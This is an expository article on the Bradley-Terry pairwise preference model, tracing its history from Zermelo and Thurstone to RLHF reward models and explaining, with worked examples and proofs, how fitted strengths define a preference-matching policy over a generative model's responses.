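# The Bradley-Terry preference model and the Bradley-Terry-optimal policy as a target distribution for generative models

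## Pairwise preferences, reward models and policies

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers one thing to another. It assigns each thing a positive number, called its strength, and the probability that the judge prefers the first thing is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Statisticians have used the model to rate chess players, foods and sports teams. AI developers use it to train generative models, which write text or draw images on request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, developers fit strengths to the comparisons, and further training steers the model towards outputs of high strength. Developers can instead aim for the Bradley-Terry policy, under which a model produces each output with a probability proportional to its strength rather than favouring the strongest output as much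 as it can.

Comparisons suit judgments that have no natural unit. One rater's 7 out of 10 for a letter of apology may be another's 5, but most people can tell which of two letters they would rather send. The statistician Ralph Bradley came to the problem from taste testing. His *Paired Comparisons* (1982) explains that people judge tastes and smells more easily when they have few samples in front of them and their senses do not tire. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human judgments. It reports that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but gives no figures for the difference. Raters watched two clips of a second or two each and needed three to five seconds to answer. The paper also compares training on comparisons with training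 on scores, using a program's true scores in place of human ones. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither was consistently better on the Atari games.

A single comparison records which option won, but not by how much. The margin can be estimated from how often raters disagree. If they pick one letter over another 95 times in 100, it is well ahead; at 55 times in 100, the two are nearly level. The Bradley-Terry model gives a formula relating the margin to the win rate.

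### Policies, entropy and KL divergence

A generative model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and samples one according to those probabilities. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, define a policy as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses, and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. For example, if a model asked to call a coin toss answers "heads" with probability 0.9 and "tails" with probability 0.1, those two probabilities are its policy for that prompt.

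Entropy measures how spread out a policy is:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The coin-caller above has an entropy of 0.325, using natural logarithms. A model that calls heads and tails equally often has an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two responses, and one that always calls heads has zero.

KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

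$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal. It is 0.368 when $p$ is the 90/10 caller and $q$ is the even one, but 0.511 when the roles are swapped, so the order matters. It is infinite if $p$ ever gives a response that $q$ never gives. Preference training usually penalizes the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the model before that training began.

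A reward model scores responses but does not generate them. It takes a prompt $x$ and a finished response $y$ and returns one number, the reward $r(x, y)$, such as 1.8 for one reply and 1.1 for another. These numbers mean little without a rule that relates them to raters' choices, and most RLHF work uses the Bradley-Terry model.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Take two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, with strengths $s_a$ and $s_b$. The probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

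$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{s_a}{s_a + s_b}$$

Suppose that a prompt has just three possible responses, A, B and C, with strengths 6, 3 and 1. The formula then fixes how often each one wins:

| Comparison | Share of combined strength | Pairwise frequency |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 6 / (6 + 3) | 2/3 |
| A against C | 6 / (6 + 1) | 6/7 |
| B against C | 3 / (3 + 1) | 3/4 |

Reward models use the same formula in a second form. Define the reward as the logarithm of the strength, $r_a = \log s_a$, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $s_a$. The result is

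$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The rewards of A, B and C are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. A leads B by 0.69, and $\sigma(0.69)$ is 2/3, as before. Equal rewards give one half.

Only ratios of strengths matter. Multiply every strength by a constant $c$ and it cancels:

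$$\frac{c\,s_a}{c\,s_a + c\,s_b} = \frac{s_a}{s_a + s_b}$$

Strengths of 60, 30 and 10 therefore give the same preference probabilities as 6, 3 and 1. In the second form, multiplying the strengths by $c$ adds $\log c$ to every reward and leaves the differences unchanged. No number of comparisons can determine the constant, so Bradley fixed it by convention, making the strengths sum to 1. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero for the same reason.

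Raheja and Pochhi call the reward "scale-free" on these grounds, which is imprecise. Adding a constant to all rewards leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, but doubling the rewards squares the strengths, to 36, 9 and 1, and raises B's win rate against C from 3/4 to 9/10. The doubled rewards still identify the best response, but they no longer reproduce the raters' frequencies.

The formula also assumes that the odds of raters' preferences multiply, which raters can violate. If the odds of A over B are 2 to 1 and the odds of B over C are 3 to 1, the odds of A over C must be 6 to 1. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this multiplication rule alone is enough to derive the model. With $n$ responses, there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise frequencies, which could in principle take any values, but the model has only $n-1$ free parameters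 to fit them.

The Bradley-Terry model sometimes fits observed preferences well. Bradley fitted it to 372 comparisons from a taste test of four versions of one product and obtained strengths of 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Tasters preferred the second version to the first in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the fitted model predicts 116. Across all the pairs, chance alone would produce a worse fit more than a third of the time. No taster compared the third version with the fourth, but the strengths imply that the third would win about 62% of the time. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted. When it didn't, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and judges may have responded to that.

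### From chess players to language models

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo first published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1928, to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo stated the formula without deriving it and tried it out on the New York tournament of 1924. The winner of that tournament, Emanuel Lasker, who was also a mathematician, wrote to thank him, but few others noticed the work. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper, and the model is named after them. Arpad Elo's rating system, which chess still uses, has the same basis.

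One of Bradley and Terry's examples, which Bradley retells, has two tasters comparing roast pork from hogs on three different diets. The first taster chose the first diet in one comparison out of ten, and the second taster chose it in seven out of ten. Pooling their choices gives that diet a middling strength that matches neither taster's preferences. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reproduces a passage in which Bradley and Terry advised readers to take logarithms of the strengths before considering differences between items. AI researchers now call those logarithms rewards.

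The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a rival model in 1927, slightly before Zermelo's. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he assumed that a judge's impression of a specimen, such as a sample of handwriting, varies from one occasion to the next according to a normal curve. The judge reports whichever of two specimens makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest case, the probability of a win again depends only on the difference between two scale values, but it is given by a normal curve instead of a logistic one. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits, so the choice between them hardly matters for ranking.

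The difference between the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models matters more when there are three or more options. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing two options should not depend on what else is on offer. Under that axiom, the probability of choosing an item from any set is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. This gives the Bradley-Terry formula when the set has two items, and the Bradley-Terry policy when it contains every possible response. Thurstone's model, which uses a normal curve, does not satisfy the axiom, so the two models' close agreement on pairs does not automatically carry over to larger sets.

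Christiano and colleagues brought the formula into modern machine learning in 2017. They added up a neural network's rewards over each of two video clips and applied the logistic function to the difference between the totals. Researchers then used the method for language models, comparing written responses instead of clips. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, Nathan Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model the backbone of reward modelling, but thinks human preferences meet almost none of the conditions that would justify reducing them to a single number.

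The Bradley-Terry formula is the same for players and responses, but responses are harder to rate. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by asking users to choose between their answers. The site had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, so each model's strength can be estimated from its own results, as Zermelo did for chess players on a smaller scale. In reward modelling, each response is a separate player and typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate its strength. The reward model instead predicts the strength from the response's text, using what it has learned from comparisons of other responses.

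Sun and colleagues also describe the assumptions about raters behind the formula. In their account, each response has one true reward, and each rater adds a personal bias to each reward and picks the response with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between a rater's two biases has a logistic distribution. A frequency of 2/3 for A over B then means that two thirds of raters favour A. The same formula could also describe a single rater who picks A two times out of three, and the comparisons alone may not distinguish the two cases.

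### Fitting rewards by maximum likelihood

To find the rewards, developers look for the ones that make the recorded choices most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and Zermelo was already using it. Assume that the comparisons are independent. The probability of the whole record is then the product of the probabilities of the single results. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the search for a maximum into the search for a minimum. One comparison, in which response $w$ won and response $l$ lost, adds this much to the loss:

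$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose a rater compares A with B and picks A. A reward model with the right rewards gave that result a probability of 2/3, so its loss is $-\log(2/3)$, or 0.405. If the rater had picked B, the loss would have been $-\log(1/3)$, or 1.099. A reward model that gives A and B equal rewards has a loss of $-\log(1/2)$, or 0.693, either way.

Over many comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts how often each response wins, not just which one wins more often. If raters pick A over B two times in three, a model that gives A a probability of 2/3 has an average loss of 0.637. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 also ranks A first, but its average loss is 0.838 because its loss is large whenever B wins. The minimum is at the correct frequency because each result moves the reward difference towards the winner by an amount proportional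 to the probability the model gave the other outcome. At that frequency, two wins for A push the difference up by 1/3 each and one win for B pushes it down by 2/3, so the changes cancel.

If one side wins every comparison, no finite difference in reward minimises the loss, because a larger difference always lowers it further. For players or foods, Hamilton and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. A set of responses that have each been compared only once cannot meet this condition. In practice, the rewards stay finite because one network has to score all the responses, and because of any restraints its designers add. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights and assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which stops any predicted frequency from rising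 above 95%.

Errors of this kind do little harm if the reward model only has to pick out the better response. Sun and colleagues argue that this is all it has to do, so any method that orders responses correctly can be used to improve a language model's output, and the Bradley-Terry model is one option among several. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 put A, B and C in the right order, but they imply that A beats B and B beats C in 73% of comparisons each, when the true figures are 67% and 75%. A model that samples responses in proportion to their strengths reproduces such errors, so it needs a more accurate reward model than a search for the best response does.

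But suppose the fit has succeeded, and raters prefer A to B in 2/3 of comparisons, A to C in 6/7 and B to C in 3/4. Raters usually prefer A to either alternative, but they still choose B over A a third of the time. How often should a model give each of the three answers?

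## How pairwise preference strengths define a distribution over responses

Suppose responses A, B and C have strengths 6, 3 and 1. A model can give A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, which are the strengths divided by their sum. When it gives either A or B, it gives A in 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or two thirds, of cases, which is also how often raters prefer A to B. The model's rates also match raters' preferences for A over C (0.6 / 0.7 = 6/7) and B over C (0.3 / 0.4 = 3/4). No other distribution over the three responses matches all three preferences.

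The general proof is short. Keep the prompt fixed and leave it out of the notation. A policy $\pi$ has the right odds for a pair of responses $a$ and $b$ if

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)} = \frac{s_a}{s_b}$$

For a finite set of responses with positive strengths, let $Z$ be the sum of all the strengths and set

$$\pi(y) = \frac{s_y}{Z}$$

These probabilities are positive and sum to 1, and $Z$ cancels from every ratio, so they define a policy with the right odds for every pair. To see that it is the only one, take any policy with the right odds and any response $c$. Every response $y$ has probability $\pi(y) = \pi(c)\,s_y/s_c$. Summing over all responses gives $\pi(c)\,Z/s_c = 1$, so $\pi(c) = s_c/Z$. Since this holds for every $c$, it determines the whole policy.

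In terms of rewards, the Bradley-Terry policy is $\pi(y) = e^{r(y)}/\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}$. Researchers also call it the preference matching policy, the implicit preference distribution or the target language model. Comparisons determine the rewards only up to an additive constant, which cancels in this formula.

The proof needs a finite set because $Z$ has to be finite. If infinitely many responses were equally strong, no policy could give them all the same positive probability. A length limit makes a language model's set of responses finite, but still enormous. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a limit of 50 tokens, there are about $10^{224}$ possible sequences. The formula defines a probability for each of them, but there are too many to compute $Z$ by adding up their strengths.

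### When the strengths exist

The proof starts from strengths, but raters only supply choices. Suppose that someone knows the true pairwise frequency for every pair and that none of them is 0 or 1. Write $o(a,b)$ for the odds of $a$ over $b$, which are $P(a \succ b)/P(b \succ a)$. Strengths that reproduce all the frequencies exist exactly when, for every three responses,

$$o(a,b)\; o(b,c)\; o(c,a) = 1$$

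In the example, the odds are 2 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 1/6 for C over A, and their product is 1. This is the multiplication rule for odds from the previous section, written as a cycle. If strengths exist, the product is $(s_a/s_b)(s_b/s_c)(s_c/s_a) = 1$. Conversely, suppose the cycle condition holds. We can choose any response $c$, give it strength 1 and give every other response a strength equal to its odds over $c$. The cycle condition then gives $o(a,b) = o(a,c)/o(b,c) = s_a/s_b$. In the example, choosing C gives A, B and C the strengths 6, 3 and 1.

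*Multialternative Neural Decision Processes* (2020) builds the distribution in the same way. It also notes that Luce introduced the condition as the product rule and that probability theorists call it the Kolmogorov criterion. The condition can easily fail. If raters were evenly split between C and A, and the other two frequencies stayed the same, the product would be 6 and no strengths would fit. Pooling raters with different tastes can produce frequencies like these.

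Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor (2024), in *Cycle conditions for “Luce rationality”*, prove that it is enough to check the condition for the groups of three that contain any one fixed response. For $n$ responses, this reduces the number of equations from $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ to $(n-1)(n-2)/2$, which for 100 responses is a reduction from 161,700 to 4,851. The smaller number equals the number of pairwise frequencies minus the number of free strengths, so each equation removes one degree of freedom that the Bradley-Terry model does not have.

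Checking groups of three is enough only if raters have compared every pair. Suppose they compare only A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. No three of these responses form a cycle, but all four do, and the odds around that cycle must also multiply to 1. If each response beats the next with odds of 2 to 1, the product is 16, so no strengths fit these odds. Comparisons that form no cycle fit the model whatever their results, so they cannot test it.

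Missing comparisons can also leave the policy undetermined. Suppose raters compare A, B and C with one another, and D with E, but never compare responses across the two groups. If D beats E two times in three, strengths of 2 and 1 fit, but so do 200 and 100. The policy gives A, B or C about 77% of the time with the first pair of strengths and about 3% of the time with the second. Both policies have the right odds for every pair that raters compared. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues prove that the strengths have one free constant for each such group, so a single policy follows only when a chain of comparisons links every response to every other. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that more data within the groups does not help.

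Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a finite record of choices gives a unique maximum-likelihood estimate if and only if it meets the condition from the previous section, that no group of responses is unbeaten by the rest. Linked comparisons alone do not guarantee this. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states Ford's theorem for strengths that sum to 1, so the estimate is itself a policy.

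Preference datasets for language models are far from meeting this condition. With one comparison per response, every pair forms a separate group, and only the reward model's generalization links the pairs. Links between prompts don't matter, since the policy has a separate $Z$ for each prompt.

### From choosing between two to choosing from the whole set

The Bradley-Terry policy has the right odds for every pair. It is tempting to read its probabilities as the shares of raters who would pick each response if they saw the whole set at once. That reading needs Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative odds of two options do not depend on the others. Let $p_T(y)$ be the probability that a judge picks $y$ from the full set $T$, and $p_S(y)$ the probability of picking it from a smaller set $S$. In symbols, the axiom is

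$$p_S(y) = \frac{p_T(y)}{\sum_{k \in S} p_T(k)}$$

Luce reasoned, as Hamilton and colleagues recount, that people often choose in stages, first narrowing the options and then picking from those left, and that for simple decisions, how they narrow the options should not affect the result. In the example, a judge's final choice is A or B with probability 0.9, and A wins within that pair with probability 2/3, so A is chosen with probability 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. Narrowing to A and C first gives 0.7 × 6/7, which is also 0.6.

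If the axiom holds and every option has a nonzero chance of being chosen, then $p_T$ is a set of strengths, any other set differs from it only by a constant factor, and choices from pairs follow the Bradley-Terry formula. But pairwise choices that follow the formula do not imply the axiom. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that the axiom is vacuous when the only data are choices between two options, and that the product rule is not sufficient once larger sets are included. Raters could match every pairwise frequency in the example and still violate the axiom when they see A, B and C together. One familiar reason the axiom fails is that two of the options are nearly identical.

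The Plackett-Luce model extends the axiom from single choices to rankings. Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, describe it as filling the places in order. A judge picks the top response from the whole set with probabilities proportional to strength, then picks the next from those that remain in the same way, until none are left. For A, B and C, the probabilities are:

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
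|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 × 3/4 | 0.450 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 × 1/4 | 0.150 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 × 6/7 | 0.257 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 × 1/7 | 0.043 |
| C, A, B | 0.1 × 2/3 | 0.067 |
| C, B, A | 0.1 × 1/3 | 0.033 |

A is above B in three of these rankings, whose probabilities add up to 2/3, the original pairwise frequency. The other two pairs also match their original frequencies. The distribution of the top-ranked response is the Bradley-Terry policy.

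Economists reach the same formula from random utility, which, like Thurstone's model, adds noise to the value of each option. Let the impression of response $y$ be $r(y) + \varepsilon_y$, where each $\varepsilon_y$ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The probability that $\varepsilon_y$ is below a number $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$, so the probability that the whole impression is below $x$ is $\exp(-s_y e^{-x})$, with $s_y = e^{r(y)}$. The judge picks the response with the highest impression. For that to be $y$, its impression must take some value $x$ and all the others must be lower:

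$$p_T(y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} s_y e^{-x} \exp(-s_y e^{-x}) \prod_{k \neq y} \exp(-s_k e^{-x})\, dx$$

The exponentials combine into $\exp(-Z e^{-x})$. Substituting $u = e^{-x}$ turns the integral into $\int_0^\infty s_y e^{-Zu}\,du$, which is $s_y/Z$. For two responses this is the Bradley-Terry formula, because the difference between two independent Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution. When the list of responses is short, we can therefore sample from the Bradley-Terry policy by adding fresh Gumbel noise to each reward and returning the response with the highest total.

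Hamilton and colleagues relay a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for why the noise might be Gumbel. Thompson and Singh treated an impression as the result of many small stimuli. If the judge responds to the strongest stimulus, the impression tends towards a Gumbel distribution for many common kinds of stimulus. If the judge responds to the average of the stimuli, the impression tends towards a normal distribution, which leads to Thurstone's model instead. Neither account is obviously right for a person comparing two essays.

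The kind of noise affects choices from the whole set even when it doesn't affect choices between pairs. Hamilton and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry formula follows if each impression has an exponential distribution whose mean is the strength. Under that assumption, A, B and C have the same pairwise frequencies as before, but a judge who sees all three picks A 63% of the time, B 31% and C 6%, instead of 60%, 30% and 10%. The Bradley-Terry policy still has the right odds for every pair but no longer matches what judges would choose from the full list, and no amount of pairwise data could reveal the difference.

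### A random walk driven by a judge's choices

A judge's choices can also produce samples from the Bradley-Terry policy without estimating strengths or computing $Z$. The sampler starts with any response. At each step, it draws another at random, and the judge picks the better of the two, which becomes the current response. Over many steps, the share of time spent at each response approaches its probability under the Bradley-Terry policy.

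Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, proposed this procedure for studying how people think about categories. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample from a distribution by moving from one possible value to another, and one standard rule for accepting a move, the Barker rule, has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula. They saw that a person making ordinary choices could therefore replace the computer in deciding which moves to accept.

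To verify that the walk works, let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability of proposing $y$ from $x$, and assume that proposals are symmetric, so that $q(y \mid x) = q(x \mid y)$. Suppose that the current response already follows the Bradley-Terry policy. The probability of being at $x$ and then moving to $y$ is

$$\frac{s_x}{Z}\; q(y \mid x)\; \frac{s_y}{s_x + s_y}$$

Swapping $x$ and $y$ leaves this expression unchanged. Moves from $x$ to $y$ are therefore as common as moves from $y$ to $x$, a property called detailed balance, so no response gains or loses probability overall. If proposals can eventually lead from any response to any other, this distribution is the only one the walk leaves unchanged. The walk converges to it from any starting point because the judge sometimes rejects a proposal, which prevents the walk from cycling through responses with a fixed period.

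In the example, suppose the walk proposes each of the other two responses half the time. It moves from A to B with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and from B to A with probability 1/3. At the Bradley-Terry policy, the flow is 0.1 per step in each direction (0.6 × 1/6 from A to B and 0.3 × 1/3 from B to A). With so few responses, the walk converges quickly. If it starts at C, the weakest response, its probabilities of being at A, B and C after three steps are 0.574, 0.321 and 0.105.

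The walk's long-run shares depend on the proposals being symmetric. If a language model instead generated each proposal independently of the current response, each response's long-run share would be proportional to its strength times its probability under the language model. If the model proposed A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, their long-run shares would be 0.46, 0.35 and 0.19.

Detailed balance also connects the walk to the cycle condition. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) proves that pairwise frequencies fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly when a walk built from them satisfies detailed balance. If they don't fit, the walk still has a long-run distribution, but its odds don't match the pairwise frequencies for some pairs. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, the walk spends a third of its time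 on each response, even though no two are evenly matched.

Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on categories they had taught to volunteers. The volunteers learned to tell fish-farm fish, whose heights clustered around an average, from ocean fish, whose heights were spread evenly. The farm fish averaged either 3.66 or 4.72 cm, with a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm. The volunteers then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm, and each choice set the next step of a walk through the possible heights. Each person produced three walks of about 80 steps, and the researchers discarded roughly the first 20 steps of each. The average heights in the remaining samples agreed well with the training averages. The spread was larger for people trained on the more variable fish, as expected, but it tended to be too large overall.

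The analysis covers 40 of the 50 people. Eight of the ten excluded had three walks that never crossed, which the researchers took as a sign that the walks had not settled, so the published results cover only cases in which the method could have worked. The excessive spread could have come from misperceiving the fish or from how people turn beliefs into choices. The derivation assumes that someone who thinks one fish is twice as likely as the other to be from the farm picks it two times in three, whereas a person trying to be right as often as possible would pick it every time. Sanborn and Griffiths allow for behaviour between or beyond these cases by raising each probability to a power $\gamma$, and the walk then samples in proportion to the results. A $\gamma$ below 1 spreads the samples out. If the category probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $\gamma$ were 2, the walk would sample them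 with probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

The exponent $\gamma$ is not a problem when a generative model only has to match raters' choices, because the Bradley-Terry policy for those choices already includes it. $\gamma$ matters only for inferring the beliefs behind the choices.

Generating text with a live judge is slow. *Gibbs Sampling with People* notes that each two-way choice gives relatively little information and that small proposed changes make the walk slow to explore. Sanborn and Griffiths got recognisable giraffes, horses, cats and dogs from one person judging stick figures with nine adjustable dimensions, but a walk through $10^{224}$ token sequences would need more judgments than anyone could collect.

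Rank Centrality, an algorithm by Negahban and colleagues, runs a similar walk using recorded comparisons instead of a live judge. It moves from one item to another with probability proportional to the share of their comparisons that the other item won. With unlimited comparisons per pair and a chain of comparisons linking all items, the walk's long-run distribution equals the strengths divided by their sum. An item gains more probability from beating strong items, because the walk visits them more often.

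If raters compare each pair in the example equally often, A gets 51% of the wins, B 36% and C 13%, a flatter distribution than the Bradley-Terry policy. In simulations with 400 items whose strengths spanned a factor of about ten, Negahban and colleagues found that Rank Centrality was about as accurate as maximum likelihood, with errors inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons per pair. Ranking items by their share of wins left errors that more comparisons of the same pairs could not remove, because some items had faced stronger opponents than others.

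For $n$ items and randomly chosen pairs, the method needs slightly more than $n \log n$ comparisons. With fewer than about that many, some items would probably be cut off from the rest. Sparse records can still produce misleading rankings. For the 36-race 2002 NASCAR season, the basic algorithm put P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett in the top two places, though each had entered only one race, in which he finished well.

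### What a reward model estimates

Most developers fit a reward model instead, and Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, prove that this amounts to estimating the same distribution. They assume that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$ over responses and prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $p^*(a)/(p^*(a) + p^*(b))$. Let $P^*_{ab}$ be the annotator's choice probabilities for a pair and $P^r_{ab}$ the ones that the reward model predicts. Their Theorem 1 concerns the average divergence between the two, over pairs drawn from some distribution $q$ that gives every pair a chance:

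$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,b) \sim q}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P^*_{ab} \,\|\, P^r_{ab}\right)\right]$$

This quantity is the ordinary reward-model loss minus a term that depends only on the annotator. By the theorem, it is at its minimum when $e^{r(y)}$ is proportional to $p^*(y)$ for every response.

KL divergence is never negative, so the minimum is zero, and reaching it requires the predicted and actual probabilities to agree on every pair. The logistic function gives different outputs for different inputs, so $r(a) - r(b)$ must equal $\log p^*(a) - \log p^*(b)$. Rearranging gives $r(a) - \log p^*(a) = r(b) - \log p^*(b)$ for every pair, so the difference between reward and log-probability is the same constant for all responses. Exponentiating the rewards and normalizing the results to sum to one cancels this constant and gives $p^*$.

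The mathematics is the uniqueness argument again, and the new part is the interpretation. Developers usually treat a reward as a score for a model to push up. Under the theorem's assumptions it is also the logarithm of a probability, so a perfectly fitted reward model already defines a generative model, apart from the problem of computing $Z$. (Using a language model's own log-probability as the reward avoids that problem, since its probabilities already sum to 1.)

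The theorem doesn't require annotators to have a distribution in mind, though the phrase "implicit preference distribution" suggests that they do. On a finite set, dividing any strengths by their sum gives a distribution, so assuming that such a distribution exists is equivalent to assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Dumoulin and colleagues caution that annotators may not follow the model exactly, and that the distribution may not be a good policy even if they do.

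The researchers illustrate the theorem with a simulated annotator who judges numbers between −10 and 10. The annotator's distribution has a narrow peak at −2.5 (standard deviation 0.25) with 40% of the probability and a wider peak at 2.5 (standard deviation 1) with the other 60%. They drew $2^{15}$ (32,768) pairs of numbers uniformly from the whole range and simulated a choice for each pair. They then trained a small neural network as a reward model on the choices alone, exponentiated its rewards and normalised them. The result closely followed the annotator's distribution, including both peaks.

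The response with the highest reward may lie outside the region that a model samples most often. The narrow peak at −2.5 is taller than the wide peak at 2.5, so −2.5 has the highest reward, and the annotator prefers it to 2.5 about 73% of the time. But a model that samples from the recovered distribution produces numbers near 2.5 more often than numbers near −2.5, because the annotator likes many numbers near 2.5 almost as much as 2.5 itself.

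The experiment tests the theorem under favorable conditions. The simulated annotator follows the formula by construction, and the data are plentiful for a one-dimensional problem. About 3,300 of the sampled numbers fell within two standard deviations of the narrow peak. Dumoulin and colleagues used the same number of comparisons in a later experiment with sentences, where the vocabulary and length limit allow the $10^{224}$ sequences mentioned above. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited data and does not guarantee that training will find the minimum. They suggest that comparisons may steer a language model in a useful direction without capturing the full distribution, which would explain why preference training works with so little data.

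Stopping short of the minimum has a consequence that is easy to miss. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, restate the result as an equivalence: fitting the annotator's choices is the same as minimising the KL divergence from $p^*$ to the policy that the rewards define. The two problems do have the same solution, but an imperfect reward model can do better on one and worse on the other. Here are two faulty reward models for A, B and C, whose true strengths are 6, 3 and 1:

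| Fitted strengths | Resulting policy | Average divergence over the three pairs | Divergence of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0.2 | 0.65, 0.33, 0.02 | 0.096 | 0.078 |
| 2.5, 3, 1 | 0.38, 0.46, 0.15 | 0.049 | 0.094 |

The reward model that underrates A predicts raters' choices better than the one that underrates C, but it gives a worse policy. Underrating C makes two of the three pairwise predictions much less accurate, but it harms the policy less because the policy should rarely produce C.

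## What matching pairwise frequencies means, and how it differs from giving the best response

A policy matches raters' preferences if it gives any two responses in the same ratio as raters choose them. To check this for responses $a$ and $b$, sample from the policy many times and keep only the samples that are $a$ or $b$. The share of $a$ among them must equal the frequency with which raters prefer $a$ to $b$:

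$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(a) + \pi(b)} = P(a \succ b)$$

The Bradley-Terry policy for A, B and C passes this check for every pair. It outputs A with probability 60%, which differs from how often A is preferred in pairwise comparisons, since A wins 67% of its comparisons with B and 86% of those with C.

Counting how often a model gives each response works for short answers, but a model almost never writes the same essay twice. For longer responses, a developer can look up the log-probabilities the model assigns to two texts. To match the pairwise frequencies, the difference between these log-probabilities must equal the difference in reward.

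*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference matching". A policy is preference matching with respect to a reward model if, for every prompt, it is the Bradley-Terry policy for that model's rewards. If the reward model is wrong about raters, the policy reproduces those errors. For example, if the model assigns rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to A, B and C, the matching policy produces them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, instead of the 60%, 30% and 10% that match the raters. Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste.

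Aiming for this policy requires two assumptions, which *Beyond RLHF* (2025) states separately. The first is that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with some underlying distribution over responses. The second connects that distribution to the target language model, the ideal model that training should produce. Comparisons can test the first assumption, for example through the cycle condition, but not the second, because it is a decision about what the model should do.

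### Predicting choices and counting favourites

A reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly does not determine what a generative model writes, because a developer can use the same rewards to build the Bradley-Terry policy, the greedy policy or anything in between. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyse only the prediction of choices. They prove that when the true pairwise frequencies do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, fitting rewards finds the closest approximation that the model allows, as measured by average KL divergence. This guarantee covers only pairs compared in the data.

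Prediction accuracy, meaning how often a model picks the winner of a comparison, is an even weaker test. If raters compare the three pairs in the example equally often, no model can pick the winner more than 76% of the time, because raters vary. Any policy that gives A more often than B and B more often than C reaches that 76% if the response it gives more often is the predicted winner. A policy that gives A, B and C 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the time therefore scores as well as the Bradley-Terry policy. To match the pairwise frequencies, a policy's own probabilities must predict them, not just rank the responses correctly.

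Pukdee and colleagues also show that comparisons can fit the Bradley-Terry model without any rater. Suppose a developer draws each "winner" from a good generator and each "loser", independently, from a bad one. The resulting frequencies fit the model exactly, with each response's strength equal to its probability under the good generator divided by its probability under the bad one. If the good generator produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the bad one produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the strengths are 3, 1 and 0.2. The matching policy gives A 71% of the time, B 24% and C 5%. It differs from the good generator because it also gives less weight to responses that the bad generator tends to produce.

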